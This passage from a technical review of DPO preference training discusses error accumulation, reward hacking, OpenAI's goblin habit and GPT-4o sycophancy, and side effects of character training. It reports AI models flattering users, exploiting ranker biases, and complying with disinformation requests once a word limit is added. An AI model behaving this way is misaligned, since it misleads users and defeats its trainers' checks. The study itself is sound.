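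If quality peaked and declined at about the same number of samples under both rankers, the classifier's errors could not be the main cause. Odd rejected answers or too small a $\beta$ would be more likely, and researchers could distinguish between these with extra runs that fixed the rejected answer as the worst of five or tuned $\beta$ for each subset size. If quality declined only under the classifier, or the gap between the two curves widened as the number of samples grew, ranking would be amplifying the classifier's errors. The researchers would also need to measure features such as length, exclamation marks and stock phrases, because a feature could spread only under the classifier well before the quality scores differed.

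## Do errors build up when sampling, ranking and training are repeated?

Trainers often repeat the procedure several times, which is called iterative DPO. The newly trained policy generates new answers, the ranker orders them, and DPO trains the policy again. Errors can build up over these rounds. The risk is greatest when the ranker's mistakes are systematic and each round continues from the last. Random mistakes also seem to do more harm as the rounds go on. Retraining the ranker on fresh, trustworthy labels reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

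### What changes from one round to the next

After one round, the policy's answers contain more of whatever the ranker scores highly. The next round still favours the same features, because ranking only compares answers with one another. If every answer has become long, a ranker that favours length still puts the longest one first.

The ranker may also become less accurate, since each round can move the policy's outputs further from the text the ranker was trained on. The empathy judges in *Echo-N1* show how large this loss of accuracy can be. Answers to the same prompt may also become more alike, which makes them harder to rank. In the earlier example of random error, halving the spread in answer quality raises the share of misordered pairs from 25% to 35%.

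The trainer must also choose a reference model for the new round. Keeping the original reference holds the policy near its starting point. Resetting the reference to the latest policy lets the policy move as far again as $\beta$ allowed in the first round. Trainers often use the same model for a round's reference and its starting weights, so experiments seldom separate their effects.

### A bias that grows by a fixed amount

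Suppose again that the ranker's score is quality plus half of length, and that true usefulness is quality minus half the square of length. Suppose also that $\beta$ is 1 and that every round ends at the best policy for the KL-penalised objective. With a fixed reference, that policy is the same in every round, so answers become 0.5 standard deviations longer in the first round and then stay at that length, however many fresh samples the ranker scores.

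If the trainer resets the reference each time, the rounds multiply. After $T$ rounds, the policy is

$$\pi_T(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{T\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model. So $T$ rounds at $\beta$ take the policy as far as a single round at $\beta/T$.

| Rounds with a reset reference | Extra length (standard deviations) | Gain in usefulness | KL divergence from that round's reference | KL divergence from the original model |
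|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.50 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 0.6 | 10 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 1.50 | 0.6 | 22.5 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 0 | 0.6 | 40 |

Length grows by the same amount each round, but the harm grows with the square of the length. Usefulness therefore peaks after four rounds and returns to its starting level after eight. A trainer who tracked only the KL divergence from the current reference would see the same small value in every round.

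A fixed reference gives less protection in practice than in this example. Pairing the top-ranked output with the bottom-ranked one produces unanimous labels, which no finite gap in implicit reward can fit exactly. If each round of training continues from the latest weights, the policy can therefore keep drifting even when the reference is fixed.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* derives the same rule in a simplified model where each answer is a number and the reward falls with its squared distance from the correct one. With a reset reference, a $\beta$ of 2 and a starting variance of 1, the distance between the policy's average answer and the correct one falls to half its starting value after one round, a quarter after three and a tenth after nine. The variance of the policy's answers shrinks in the same proportion. The accumulation is helpful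 here because the proof assumes that the ranker uses the true reward. If the ranker gave its highest score to a different number, the policy would converge on that number just as quickly.

### What fresh samples can and can't correct

The main argument for sampling again is that it covers answers missing from the original data. The DPO loss does not constrain those answers, so in the three-answer example a policy could end up with 99% of its probability on an answer that nobody had judged. That answer would then dominate the next round's samples. If it were bad, a competent ranker would reject it whenever a better one appeared beside it. With eight samples per prompt, that would happen on about 8% of prompts, giving some 770 pairs from 10,000 prompts. Sampling again earlier, when the policy had drifted less, would yield many more of these corrections.

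This argument depends on the ranker recognising the bad answer, but the ranker may be least reliable on the kind of text that the policy has drifted towards. Fresh samples also don't correct a mistake that the ranker repeats. In the length example, the answers could keep growing longer even if every round used new samples.

The sampling-quality study tested repeated training on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In each of two rounds, the current model wrote 16 answers per prompt, and a Skywork reward model picked the best as the new chosen answer. Models trained on these new answers beat models trained repeatedly on the original data in 52.4% of comparisons after one round and 54.1% after two. However, the same Skywork model judged these comparisons, so the study also ran four standard benchmarks.

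| Model | MMLU (general knowledge) | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | IFEval (following precise instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the original data | 64.0% | 58.9% | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| After round 1 | 62.9% | 55.2% | 80.8% | 76.2% |
| After round 2 | 61.6% | 57.1% | 77.0% | 68.6% |

The study concludes that it found no consistent evidence of reward hacking, which is a generous reading of the second round. In that round, the reward rose while three of the four benchmark scores fell, one by more than 7 points. The policy may have lost these skills for reasons unrelated to the ranker's mistakes, but the results are not reassuring. Two rounds are also too few to show whether errors accumulate. In the length example, usefulness was still rising at that stage.

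### Random errors over three rounds

In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) measured how random label errors affect repeated training. They ran three rounds of DPO on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, and reset the reference model after each round. Between rounds, the current policy wrote new answers and the reward model UltraRM-13B ranked them. Fu and Xue then flipped a share of the labels at random. The table shows how often GPT-4.1-nano preferred the trained model's answers to those of the model before DPO.

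| Labels flipped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% |

Without added errors, the win rate was still rising after three rounds, though by less each time. With 10% or 30% of the labels flipped, it peaked in the second round. The gap in win rate between unflipped labels and 30% flipped labels grew from 5 points in the first round to 7 in the second and 11 in the third.

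The last two rows are weaker evidence that errors accumulate. When 70% of the labels are wrong, most favour the worse answer, so successful training on them would steadily lower the win rate. When half are wrong, the labels carry no information, and the win rate hardly changed.

With 10% of the labels flipped, the drop of 1.8 points in the third round could be chance, since the test had only 1,000 prompts. But on prompts from UltraFeedback, which the training hadn't used, the win rate fell from 57.4% to 51.1%. UltraRM's score for the answers also fell, from 0.621 to 0.589, so the policy was not getting higher scores from the ranker at the expense of quality. The decline must have another cause, such as the flipped labels or DPO lowering the probability of good answers.

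As a remedy, Fu and Xue use a weighted average of all the policies so far as the next reference. With 10% of labels flipped, this raised the third-round win rate from 59.7% to 68.4%. With no labels flipped, it raised the win rate from 63.9% to 70.8%, so the benefit can't come only from protection against label errors. With 70% flipped, the averaged version declined as well. None of these runs included errors tied to a feature such as length.

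### When the model ranks its own answers

In self-rewarding training, the policy also ranks its own outputs, so any change in the policy can change the next round's labels. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) analyses a version for small models in which the implicit reward ranks the answers. A model that has become slightly more likely to give answer A than answer B, relative to the reference, labels A as the winner, and DPO then widens the gap.

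If the difference in implicit reward is only 0.1, A should win 52.5% of the time under Bradley-Terry, but the label counts A's win as certain. If training widens the difference to 1, A's implied chance of winning rises to 73%, although training has added no information about either answer. Wang and colleagues call this overconfident labelling, and suspect that the bias builds up and explains why the gains from self-rewarding can fade after several rounds in models of around 7 billion parameters.

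Their remedy compares the current model's rankings with those of the previous round's model. Where the two disagree, the label is less certain, so the loss gives some weight to the opposite preference. The implicit reward gap that minimises the loss is then finite. Wang and colleagues report better alignment and more consistent rankings with this method. But two successive versions of one model are likely to share systematic mistakes. If both overrate flattery, their rankings will agree and the method will leave those labels almost unchanged.

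*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers a more optimistic theory, proving that dependence on the initial model decays exponentially over the rounds. Its reward is the log of the probability that the model itself gives an answer, so the guarantee concerns internal consistency, not quality as an outside judge would measure it. This reward can reinforce the model's initial errors. Under a KL penalty with a reset reference and $\beta = 1$, it squares every probability in each round and rescales them to sum to one. A model that gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time would give the wrong one 69% of the time after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. The log-odds between two answers double each round, whereas with a fixed outside ranker they would change by a constant amount.

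Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, avoid ranking because they expect a policy to exploit the stylistic biases of an AI judge. Instead, a second model writes questions with hints, and the policy answers each question with and without the hint. The answer with the hint is treated as the chosen one and the other as the rejected one. The second model is rewarded when its hint makes the policy's unaided answer much less likely. This reward is also a proxy, and they had to add penalties for long hints and repeated questions. To keep training stable, they also discard the half of the pairs in which the hint changed the policy's predictions most.

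Running several rounds improved results by up to 3.7 points on AlpacaEval and 5.2 points on a mathematics competition. The accompanying theorem guarantees that at least one round, though not necessarily the last, produces a good policy. This guarantee holds only if the questions cover a wide enough range and few of the assumed preferences are wrong.

### Retraining the ranker and restarting the policy

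In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied what happens when the ranker improves along with the policy. In each of four rounds, a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy answered 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of those answers. Wolf and colleagues then trained a new proxy reward model on the labels and optimised the policy against it with reinforcement learning. The proxies had 70 or 160 million parameters, about the size of a small trait classifier.

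Over-optimisation became milder with each round but never disappeared, and most versions improved little after the third round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, policies that restarted from the original model still scored above zero at that divergence. Training the proxy on the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the newest labels or a sample of constant size.

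The policy that each round started from also made a large difference. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable choice, although it gives up whatever the previous policy had learned. Policies that continued from the previous round accumulated KL divergence and could not recover once they had over-optimised. Their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, while policies that restarted and had access to similar data improved each time. These results come from reinforcement learning on very small models, so the numbers may not carry over to DPO. They also depend on fresh gold labels. New samples scored by the same classifier in every round give a trainer no new information about that classifier's mistakes.

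Restarting also helped with DPO in an experiment without a ranker. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model a trait such as superstitious optimism. They then ran DPO repeatedly, with chosen answers from the latest model and rejected ones from the original. The trait grew in many runs, sometimes to an extreme, when each cycle continued from the latest model, which was also the reference. When each cycle restarted from the original model, the trait grew only in a set-up with a constant learning rate and a large data set, and it stopped growing after the second cycle.

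Short training probably explains part of this difference. Under Pan and colleagues' formula for DPO's target, each cycle multiplies the log of every probability ratio between the latest and the original model by $1/\beta$ if the run restarts, and by $1 + 1/\beta$ if it continues. At $\beta = 0.1$, the factors are 10 and 11, so both targets greatly strengthen the trait. But real runs stop long before they reach the target, so a run that restarts has to relearn the trait each cycle, while one that continues keeps what it has gained. Restarting may therefore protect much less if each cycle is long.

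A few rounds may still be worthwhile if developers measure quality after each one. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes up to six rounds of DPO on a model that puts a language model's internal activations into words. Most of the improvement came in the first few rounds, but repetition within the outputs kept increasing. The researchers therefore chose a checkpoint by its validation score rather than using the last one.

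### Can a cautious first round make later ones worse?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a larger $\beta$ in the first round led to more damage from over-optimisation later, even though it should leave the policy closer to text that the ranker judges accurately. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO at three values of $\beta$, then continued with online reinforcement learning against three small reward models. They used accuracy on school mathematics problems to measure true quality. Their measure of damage from over-optimisation was 31.1 at $\beta = 0.31$, 43.0 at $\beta = 1.0$ and 145.8 at $\beta = 2.38$.

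The evidence is too weak to support this conclusion. Three values would fall in increasing order one time in six by chance. The second stage also applied a KL penalty that scaled with $\beta$, so the runs differed in more than their first round.

The damage measure also has a problem. Sahoo and colleagues divide the proxy score and the true score by their starting values, then subtract the true ratio from the proxy ratio. The difference was negative for most of the training, so true accuracy had risen more, relative to its start, than the proxy score. In the run with the lowest $\beta$, the difference reached about −3 million. A starting accuracy of zero would explain this, because the formula would then divide later accuracy by a tiny constant meant to prevent division by zero. The measure counts only positive differences, so that run could show little damage whatever the policy had learned.

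The measurements and proof also fail to support the mechanism Sahoo and colleagues propose, in which a larger $\beta$ makes the policy's answers less varied and therefore easier to push towards the reward models' mistakes. Entropy, a measure of that variety, was between 0.81 and 0.82 for all three policies after DPO. Their proof shows that entropy rises with $\beta$, although the proposition it is meant to support states that entropy falls.

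## What does the divergence look like when the target is a character trait?

A model trained to show a character trait can go wrong in ways that a general quality score would miss. It may reduce the trait to a few stock phrases, exaggerate it, show it in conversations where nobody wants it, or change in ways unrelated to the trait. The two best-documented cases, both from OpenAI's ChatGPT, involved reinforcement learning, while the evidence on DPO comes from open models. Some of these failures occur because the ranker misjudges the trait, others because the target leaves out something important, and others because a sound signal changes behaviour well beyond the answers the trainers had in mind.

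### The goblins

ChatGPT used to offer a personality called Nerdy. The published part of its instructions describes a "playful and wise AI mentor" who loves knowledge and avoids self-seriousness, and doesn't mention creatures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how training for this personality gave several generations of models a habit of putting goblins and gremlins in their metaphors.

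OpenAI first noticed the habit in November 2025. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and by then the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Nerdy therefore had about 78 times as many goblin mentions per answer as the rest of ChatGPT.

To find the cause, OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that used these words with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the data sets. This figure doesn't show how large the bonus was, but as with the stock phrase earlier, a small bonus can be enough if the KL penalty is weak.

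A single goblin may well make an answer more playful, so the reward was not simply wrong. The problem was the repetition, which a ranker can't detect if it scores one answer at a time. A trait classifier that ranks answers for DPO would miss it for the same reason. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* (2026) makes a related distinction between the word sequences that a model repeats and the behaviour they add up to.

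The habit also spread to other conversations, which was a separate failure. The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet creature mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion without them. OpenAI also describes a second route, in which model outputs can become examples for later supervised fine-tuning, so the next model learns to imitate any habit they contain. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and further investigation also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.5 never launched with it. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4.

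### Why some habits spread

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, reproduced the habit with supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. They told a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to be a nerdy, playful mentor and always mention a goblin, collected its answers to ordinary requests, and kept only the answers that mentioned one. They then trained separate models on these answers, each with a different system prompt. These prompts, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, didn't ask for goblins.

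| System prompt in training | Answers with goblins under that prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen 4B | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| "You are a helpful assistant", Llama 8B | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| A distinctive persona (average of three) | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt, then a distinctive persona | 72.8% | 68.0% |

The other prompts for the two "helpful assistant" models included a noir detective, a Python programmer and a ban on talking about creatures. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* reported that OpenAI had added almost the same ban to its coding tool Codex.

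Training under the generic prompt spread the habit widely, but training under a distinctive persona barely spread it unless the model had already learned the habit without a system prompt. That earlier training alone produced goblins in 46.4% of answers under other prompts, and the persona training raised the share to 68.0%. Earlier training on one habit could also make a different one spread more. After goblin training without a system prompt, training in sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) under a persona left a gap of 7.4 percentage points between that persona and other prompts, down from 20.7.

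Zhao and colleagues explain this by supposing that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every prompt, so training that changes the default affects behaviour everywhere. To test this, they averaged each model's internal activations over 10,000 web texts under each system prompt, and measured the distance from the average without a system prompt. The greater this distance before training, the less the behaviour spread afterwards. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama, averaged over four behaviours. They also trained the "helpful assistant" version of Qwen with a penalty for changing the answers it gives without a system prompt. Goblins then appeared in 61.0% of answers under the training prompt, but in only 4.5% under other prompts.

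These results don't fit OpenAI's account perfectly. When Zhao and colleagues trained under the first line of OpenAI's Nerdy instructions, the gap between that prompt and the others was 61.9 points, so the habit mostly appeared under the prompt used in training. One possible explanation is that equal relative increases can correspond to very different absolute ones. If mentions rise from 1% to 5% with the Nerdy instructions and from 0.01% to 0.05% without them, both have increased fivefold. The reuse of outputs could then explain much of the remaining spread, since fine-tuning on them without the Nerdy instructions would change the default persona directly. OpenAI hasn't published the absolute rates that would settle this.

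### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, such as better use of memory and fresher data, together weakened the primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI called this an early assessment and reported no experiment that isolates the effect of each change.

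Adding a useful signal, such as user ratings, can make flattery raise an answer's overall score instead of lowering it. Suppose flattery lowers an answer's score on the primary signal by 1 and raises its user rating by 2. If the primary signal has a weight of 80% and the ratings 20%, flattery lowers the overall score by 0.4. If the weights are 60% and 40%, flattery raises it by 0.2.

This looks more like a badly specified target than a ranker error, because the ratings may have recorded users' reactions quite accurately. A thumbs-up measures whether someone liked an answer at the time, but OpenAI wanted answers that were good for people. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

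The new model did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In small trials, users seemed to like the model, but these trials relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences, so they shared the weakness of the new reward. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

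### What carries over to direct preference methods

DPO on a fixed set of pairs should be slower than reinforcement learning to make a rare phrase common, because it never rewards the policy's new answers. Repeated rounds of sampling and ranking remove some of this protection.

Other parts of the two cases don't depend on reinforcement learning. A ranker that scores answers with goblins slightly higher puts more goblins in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones. When a score combines several signals, changing their weights can change which of two answers wins, as in the flattery example. The DPO loss also has no term for system prompts outside the data, so nothing in it stops a habit learned under one prompt from appearing under another. Supervised fine-tuning has the same gap, so the results of Zhao and colleagues are relevant here, although they didn't test DPO.

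### A harmful habit from DPO pairs

The Allen Institute for AI released versions of its open OLMo 2 models from before and after DPO. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, describes a harmful behaviour that appeared between the two. Both versions of the 7-billion-parameter model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. But when the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)", the version after DPO complied in 95% of attempts, while the earlier version still always refused. Goodfire also found a sharp rise in harmful answers across 120 real user prompts that combined a harmful request with a formatting instruction. The effect was even stronger in the 32-billion-parameter model.

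Goodfire traced the habit using 150 prompts on which it appeared only after DPO. For each prompt, the researchers ran the answers from before and after DPO through the pre-DPO model, averaged the internal activations over each answer, and subtracted one average from the other. The mean of these differences gave a direction representing the change in behaviour. They then calculated the difference in activations between the chosen and rejected answers in each of the 378,000 training pairs, and ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched that direction. The top pairs were mostly crude or explicit requests, often with detailed instructions about tone and format, in which the chosen answer complied and the rejected one refused.

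To check that these pairs really caused the habit, Goodfire changed the data and repeated the DPO training.

| Change to the training pairs | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs with answers from four of the 20 models that wrote the data | 84% |

Swapping pairs slightly lowered scores in school mathematics, but removing them had no noticeable effect. Removing or swapping the top-ranked pairs made the model refuse harmless requests a little more often. The 84% is somewhat inflated, because Goodfire tried four ways of picking the models to exclude and this was the best result.

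GPT-4o graded several models' answers to each prompt, and the highest-scoring answer became the chosen one. Goodfire takes the effect of swapping as a sign that many pairs had the wrong label, but training a model to prefer refusals would reduce harmful answers even if the original labels were right. Several of the top pairs involved tasteless comedy, such as a poem mocking a public figure's looks, and reasonable people could disagree about whether refusing is better. The labels were also inconsistent. In one of the lowest-ranked pairs, the chosen answer refused to write a sarcastic review of a children's TV show.

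So the case probably involves both a target that didn't define when to refuse and a signal that generalised too widely. The top pairs taught the model to comply with crude requests that came with detailed instructions, and it then wrote disinformation when someone added a word limit. Relabelling the pairs under a clear refusal policy would show how many were mistakes.

### Exaggeration and side effects

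DPO can also make a trait more extreme than intended. In *BIG5-CHAT*, models trained with DPO to be high or low in each Big Five trait took a personality questionnaire scored from 1 to 5. They averaged 4.9 when the target was high and 1.2 when it was low. Prompting a model with examples gave much milder averages of 3.7 and 2.3. Few people would score so close to the ends of the scale on every trait. The label on each preference pair shows only which answer has more of the trait, not how much is enough.

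The questionnaire measures how a model describes itself, which may differ from how it behaves. Its scores can also reflect a general tendency to agree with statements. In *Personality in weight space*, an unpublished project on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the model's average rating across a questionnaire's statements was 4.0 before any trait training, on a scale where 3 is neutral. If training makes such a model agree more, its scores can change even if its personality hasn't.

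*Side Effects of Character Training* measures behaviour instead. It uses 11 of the personas that Maiya and colleagues trained, all based on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The models answer moral dilemmas, and other models in the group judge which answers better fit a written description of each trait. The paper converts these judgements into Elo scores, a scale from chess on which a gain of 156 points means the underlying score has grown about 2.5 times.

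On average, training raised the intended trait by 156 points. The gains ranged from 241 for sycophancy to 15 for goodness. Goodness probably rose so little because the original model had already learned to be helpful and harmless. Training also had large side effects on other traits. The sarcastic model gained 140 points on a description of misaligned behaviour, more than the 115 gained by the model trained on that description. Every persona except goodness, including the loving one, scored lower on goodness than the original model.

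A ranker cannot have caused these results, because a teacher model wrote every chosen answer. The remaining possible causes are the target itself and how the model generalised from it. When the original model was given the description of sarcasm in its system prompt, its answers did not score as misaligned, and the judges treated the sarcasm as an obvious performance. The description alone was not enough to cause the problem. The teacher may have written a harsher kind of sarcasm, or training may have changed more than the tone of the answers.

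Some of these effects came from the introspection stage that follows DPO, but the loving persona shows that DPO alone can cause them. Much of its gain in lovingness appeared during DPO, and its goodness fell in the same stage. Some intermediate checkpoints matched or beat the final DPO checkpoint, so further DPO training brought little benefit on the target trait, at least for this persona.

The judging method has weaknesses. Some of the judges were misaligned models, which *Side Effects of Character Training* warns may be poor judges of anything, including misalignment. The prompts were also all moral dilemmas, where sarcasm may look more sinister than it would in a chat about films.

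*Persona Cartography* (2026) looks for side effects among the Big Five traits. It trains adapters, small sets of weights added to a model, to strengthen or weaken one trait at a time in six models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. The adapters for agreeableness also changed how sycophantic the models were, and those for neuroticism changed how often they expressed frustration. A control adapter, trained with instructions to leave all five traits alone, changed how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave in to mistaken criticism almost as much as the adapter for high agreeableness did. At least some side effects therefore come from the training procedure itself.

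The working notes *OCEAN dials replication (spider plots)* (2026) give figures for adapters trained with DPO alone on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. A judge that didn't know which adapter was in use rated the answers from 1 to 7 on each trait. The notes report each change as a share of the room left on the scale, which the table converts back into points for the five strengthening adapters.

| Trait the adapter strengthens | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Emotional stability | Openness |
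|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | **+1.8** | +0.9 | −1.6 | −0.4 | −1.3 |
| Agreeableness | +0.2 | **+1.4** | −1.2 | +0.5 | −1.2 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.1 | −0.2 | **+0.5** | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| Emotional stability | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 | **+0.2** | −0.7 |
| Openness | −0.2 | −0.2 | −1.6 | −0.5 | **+1.0** |

Of the ten adapters, including those that weaken a trait, eight moved the intended trait most, according to the notes. Measured in points, though, the adapter for openness lowered conscientiousness by more than it raised openness, and the one for extraversion lowered conscientiousness almost as much as it raised extraversion. The original model scored about 5.6 on both conscientiousness and openness, so it had more room to fall than to rise. Each figure comes from one adapter and 24 answers, and the judge may have read chatty answers as careless.

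Reinforcement learning can have similar side effects. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a model on rules that included avoiding harm. Two of the model's three versions took harmful actions somewhat more often in a test of AI agents.

### Finding the cause

A trainer who finds an unwanted change can narrow down the cause with three tests.

| Test | Ranker was wrong | Target was badly specified | Signal generalised too widely |
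|---|---|---|---|
| An independent judge of the trait re-ranks some training pairs | Often disagrees with the labels | Mostly agrees | Mostly agrees |
| People rate answers to new prompts of the kind used in training | The trait is weak, or only its surface marks appear | The trait is clear, but the answers are worse | The trait is clear and the answers are good |
| The model answers prompts where the trait should be absent | Surface marks may appear | Result varies | The trait or another change appears |

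Real cases can fit more than one column. The goblins combined a reward for a surface mark with spread to other prompts.

The first test works only if the judge doesn't share the ranker's weaknesses. A second classifier trained on the same labels may well repeat the first one's mistakes, much as OpenAI's user trials repeated the bias in the thumbs-up ratings. Asking the judge about sycophancy separately from warmth would also help. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which measures how sycophantic a conversation seems to people, finds that perceived sycophancy correlates with perceived empathy and agreeableness, so a judge who rates only warmth could give a sycophantic answer full marks. The paper also reports that language models can apply the scale much as human raters do.

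An audit of the pairs should also count words and phrases. If "goblin" is more common in the chosen answers even when the independent judge rates both answers in a pair as equally playful, the ranker is rewarding the word itself.

For a warmth classifier, prompts where the trait should be absent might include requests for code, a legal summary or a translation. The system prompt should also vary, since the goblin experiments show that a habit can be common under one system prompt and almost absent under another. The original model has to answer the same prompts, because it may already have had the habit. A control model trained by the same procedure without the target trait, as in *Persona Cartography*, shows which changes come from the procedure.

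Measuring a change in a rare habit requires a large sample. If a word appears in 0.1% of answers and its frequency rises by 175%, as "goblin" did, 1,000 prompts would produce about one case before training and three after. Detecting the change reliably would take about 10,000 answers from each model.

These tests can suggest a cause but can't confirm it. Stronger evidence comes from removing the suspect pairs and retraining, as Goodfire did, with a comparison run that removes the same number of pairs at random. If the unwanted behaviour falls only when the suspect pairs are removed, those pairs helped to cause it, whether or not their labels were correct.

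## What reduces the divergence, and at what cost?

Trainers can change the loss, the labels, the ranker or the amount of training. A different loss can stop DPO from lowering the probability of the chosen answers, and a noise correction can compensate for random labelling mistakes. Neither helps much if the ranker consistently favours something like length, because the loss has no other information about which answer is better. Correcting that bias takes evidence from outside the ranker, such as human ratings.

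### Adding the chosen answer's likelihood

The simplest change to the DPO loss adds a term that rewards the policy for keeping the chosen answer likely:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

Here $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the chosen answer, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the new term. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this version DPO+NLL, after the negative log-likelihood it adds.

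The best result for it comes from school mathematics. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model write 30 solutions to each problem. They then paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. The table shows accuracy after one round of training.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| DPO | 61.8% |
| Imitating the correct solutions only | 65.2% |
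| DPO+NLL, same pairs as DPO | 73.1% |

Correct solutions became less likely during training with DPO, but more likely when an NLL term was added. Imitation alone raised the probability of incorrect solutions as well as correct ones, so both parts of the loss seem to matter. Pang and colleagues labelled solutions by checking the final answer, which leaves little room for ranker error. The 11-point gain is therefore evidence of how the NLL term affects likelihood displacement, but not of how it would perform with a biased ranker.

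*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu et al., 2024) derives almost the same loss from theory. Many reward functions fit a finite set of labels about equally well, and some overrate answers that nobody compared. To guard against this, the policy is optimised against the least favourable reward function that still fits the labels. Rewritten with DPO's implicit reward, this objective becomes the DPO loss plus a likelihood term with weight $\eta\beta$ and no division by length. The method is called Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO).

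In their example, three answers have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the reference model gives them 45%, 45% and 10% of the time. The data contain one comparison, in which the first answer is preferred to the second. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the second answer has zero probability, so a policy that splits evenly between the best answer and the worst minimises it. That policy has a mean reward of 0.5, down from the reference model's 0.675. With the extra term, the only optimal policy gives the best answer every time.

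The measured gains were smaller than the example suggests. In tests on two models of about 7 billion parameters, with GPT-4 as the judge, answers from the RPO-trained version beat those from the DPO-trained version in 56% and 54% of comparisons. Each model had 150 comparisons, which gives a standard error of 4 points. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for one model and barely changed for the other.

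The term also has a drawback when the ranker is unreliable. On its own, it is lowest when the policy reproduces the distribution of the chosen answers, including their mistakes. In the earlier rare-trait example, a stock phrase occurred in under 5% of the model's answers and 51% of the chosen ones, so the likelihood term would pull the phrase's frequency towards 51%. That is at least a finite target, which DPO lacks. A fall in the chosen answers' probability does not always need to be prevented. *AIPO* (2024) reports a model that improved over repeated rounds while its chosen and rejected answers both became less likely, though the paper still adds the term for stability.

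### Stronger restraints in the loss

The KL divergence barely increases when a rare answer becomes much more common. Suppose the reference model gives some answer once in a million times and the policy gives it 1% of the time. The answer is now 10,000 times as likely, yet the KL divergence is only 0.08. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that, for this sort of reason, the KL penalty is too weak to prevent overfitting. It adds a penalty on the chi-squared divergence, which is half the average of $(t-1)^2$ over the reference model's answers, where $t$ is an answer's new probability divided by its old one. In the example, the chi-squared divergence is about 50.

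Solving for the optimal policy under both penalties changes one expression in DPO. The implicit reward $\beta\log t$ becomes

$$\beta\,(t + \log t)$$

If one answer's probability stays the same and another answer's reward is higher by 1, DPO's target at $\beta = 0.1$ makes the better answer 22,000 times as likely as it was before training. Chi-squared preference optimisation makes it about 9 times as likely. Its guarantee depends on how well the data cover one good policy, whereas guarantees for DPO need the data to cover every policy that training might reach.

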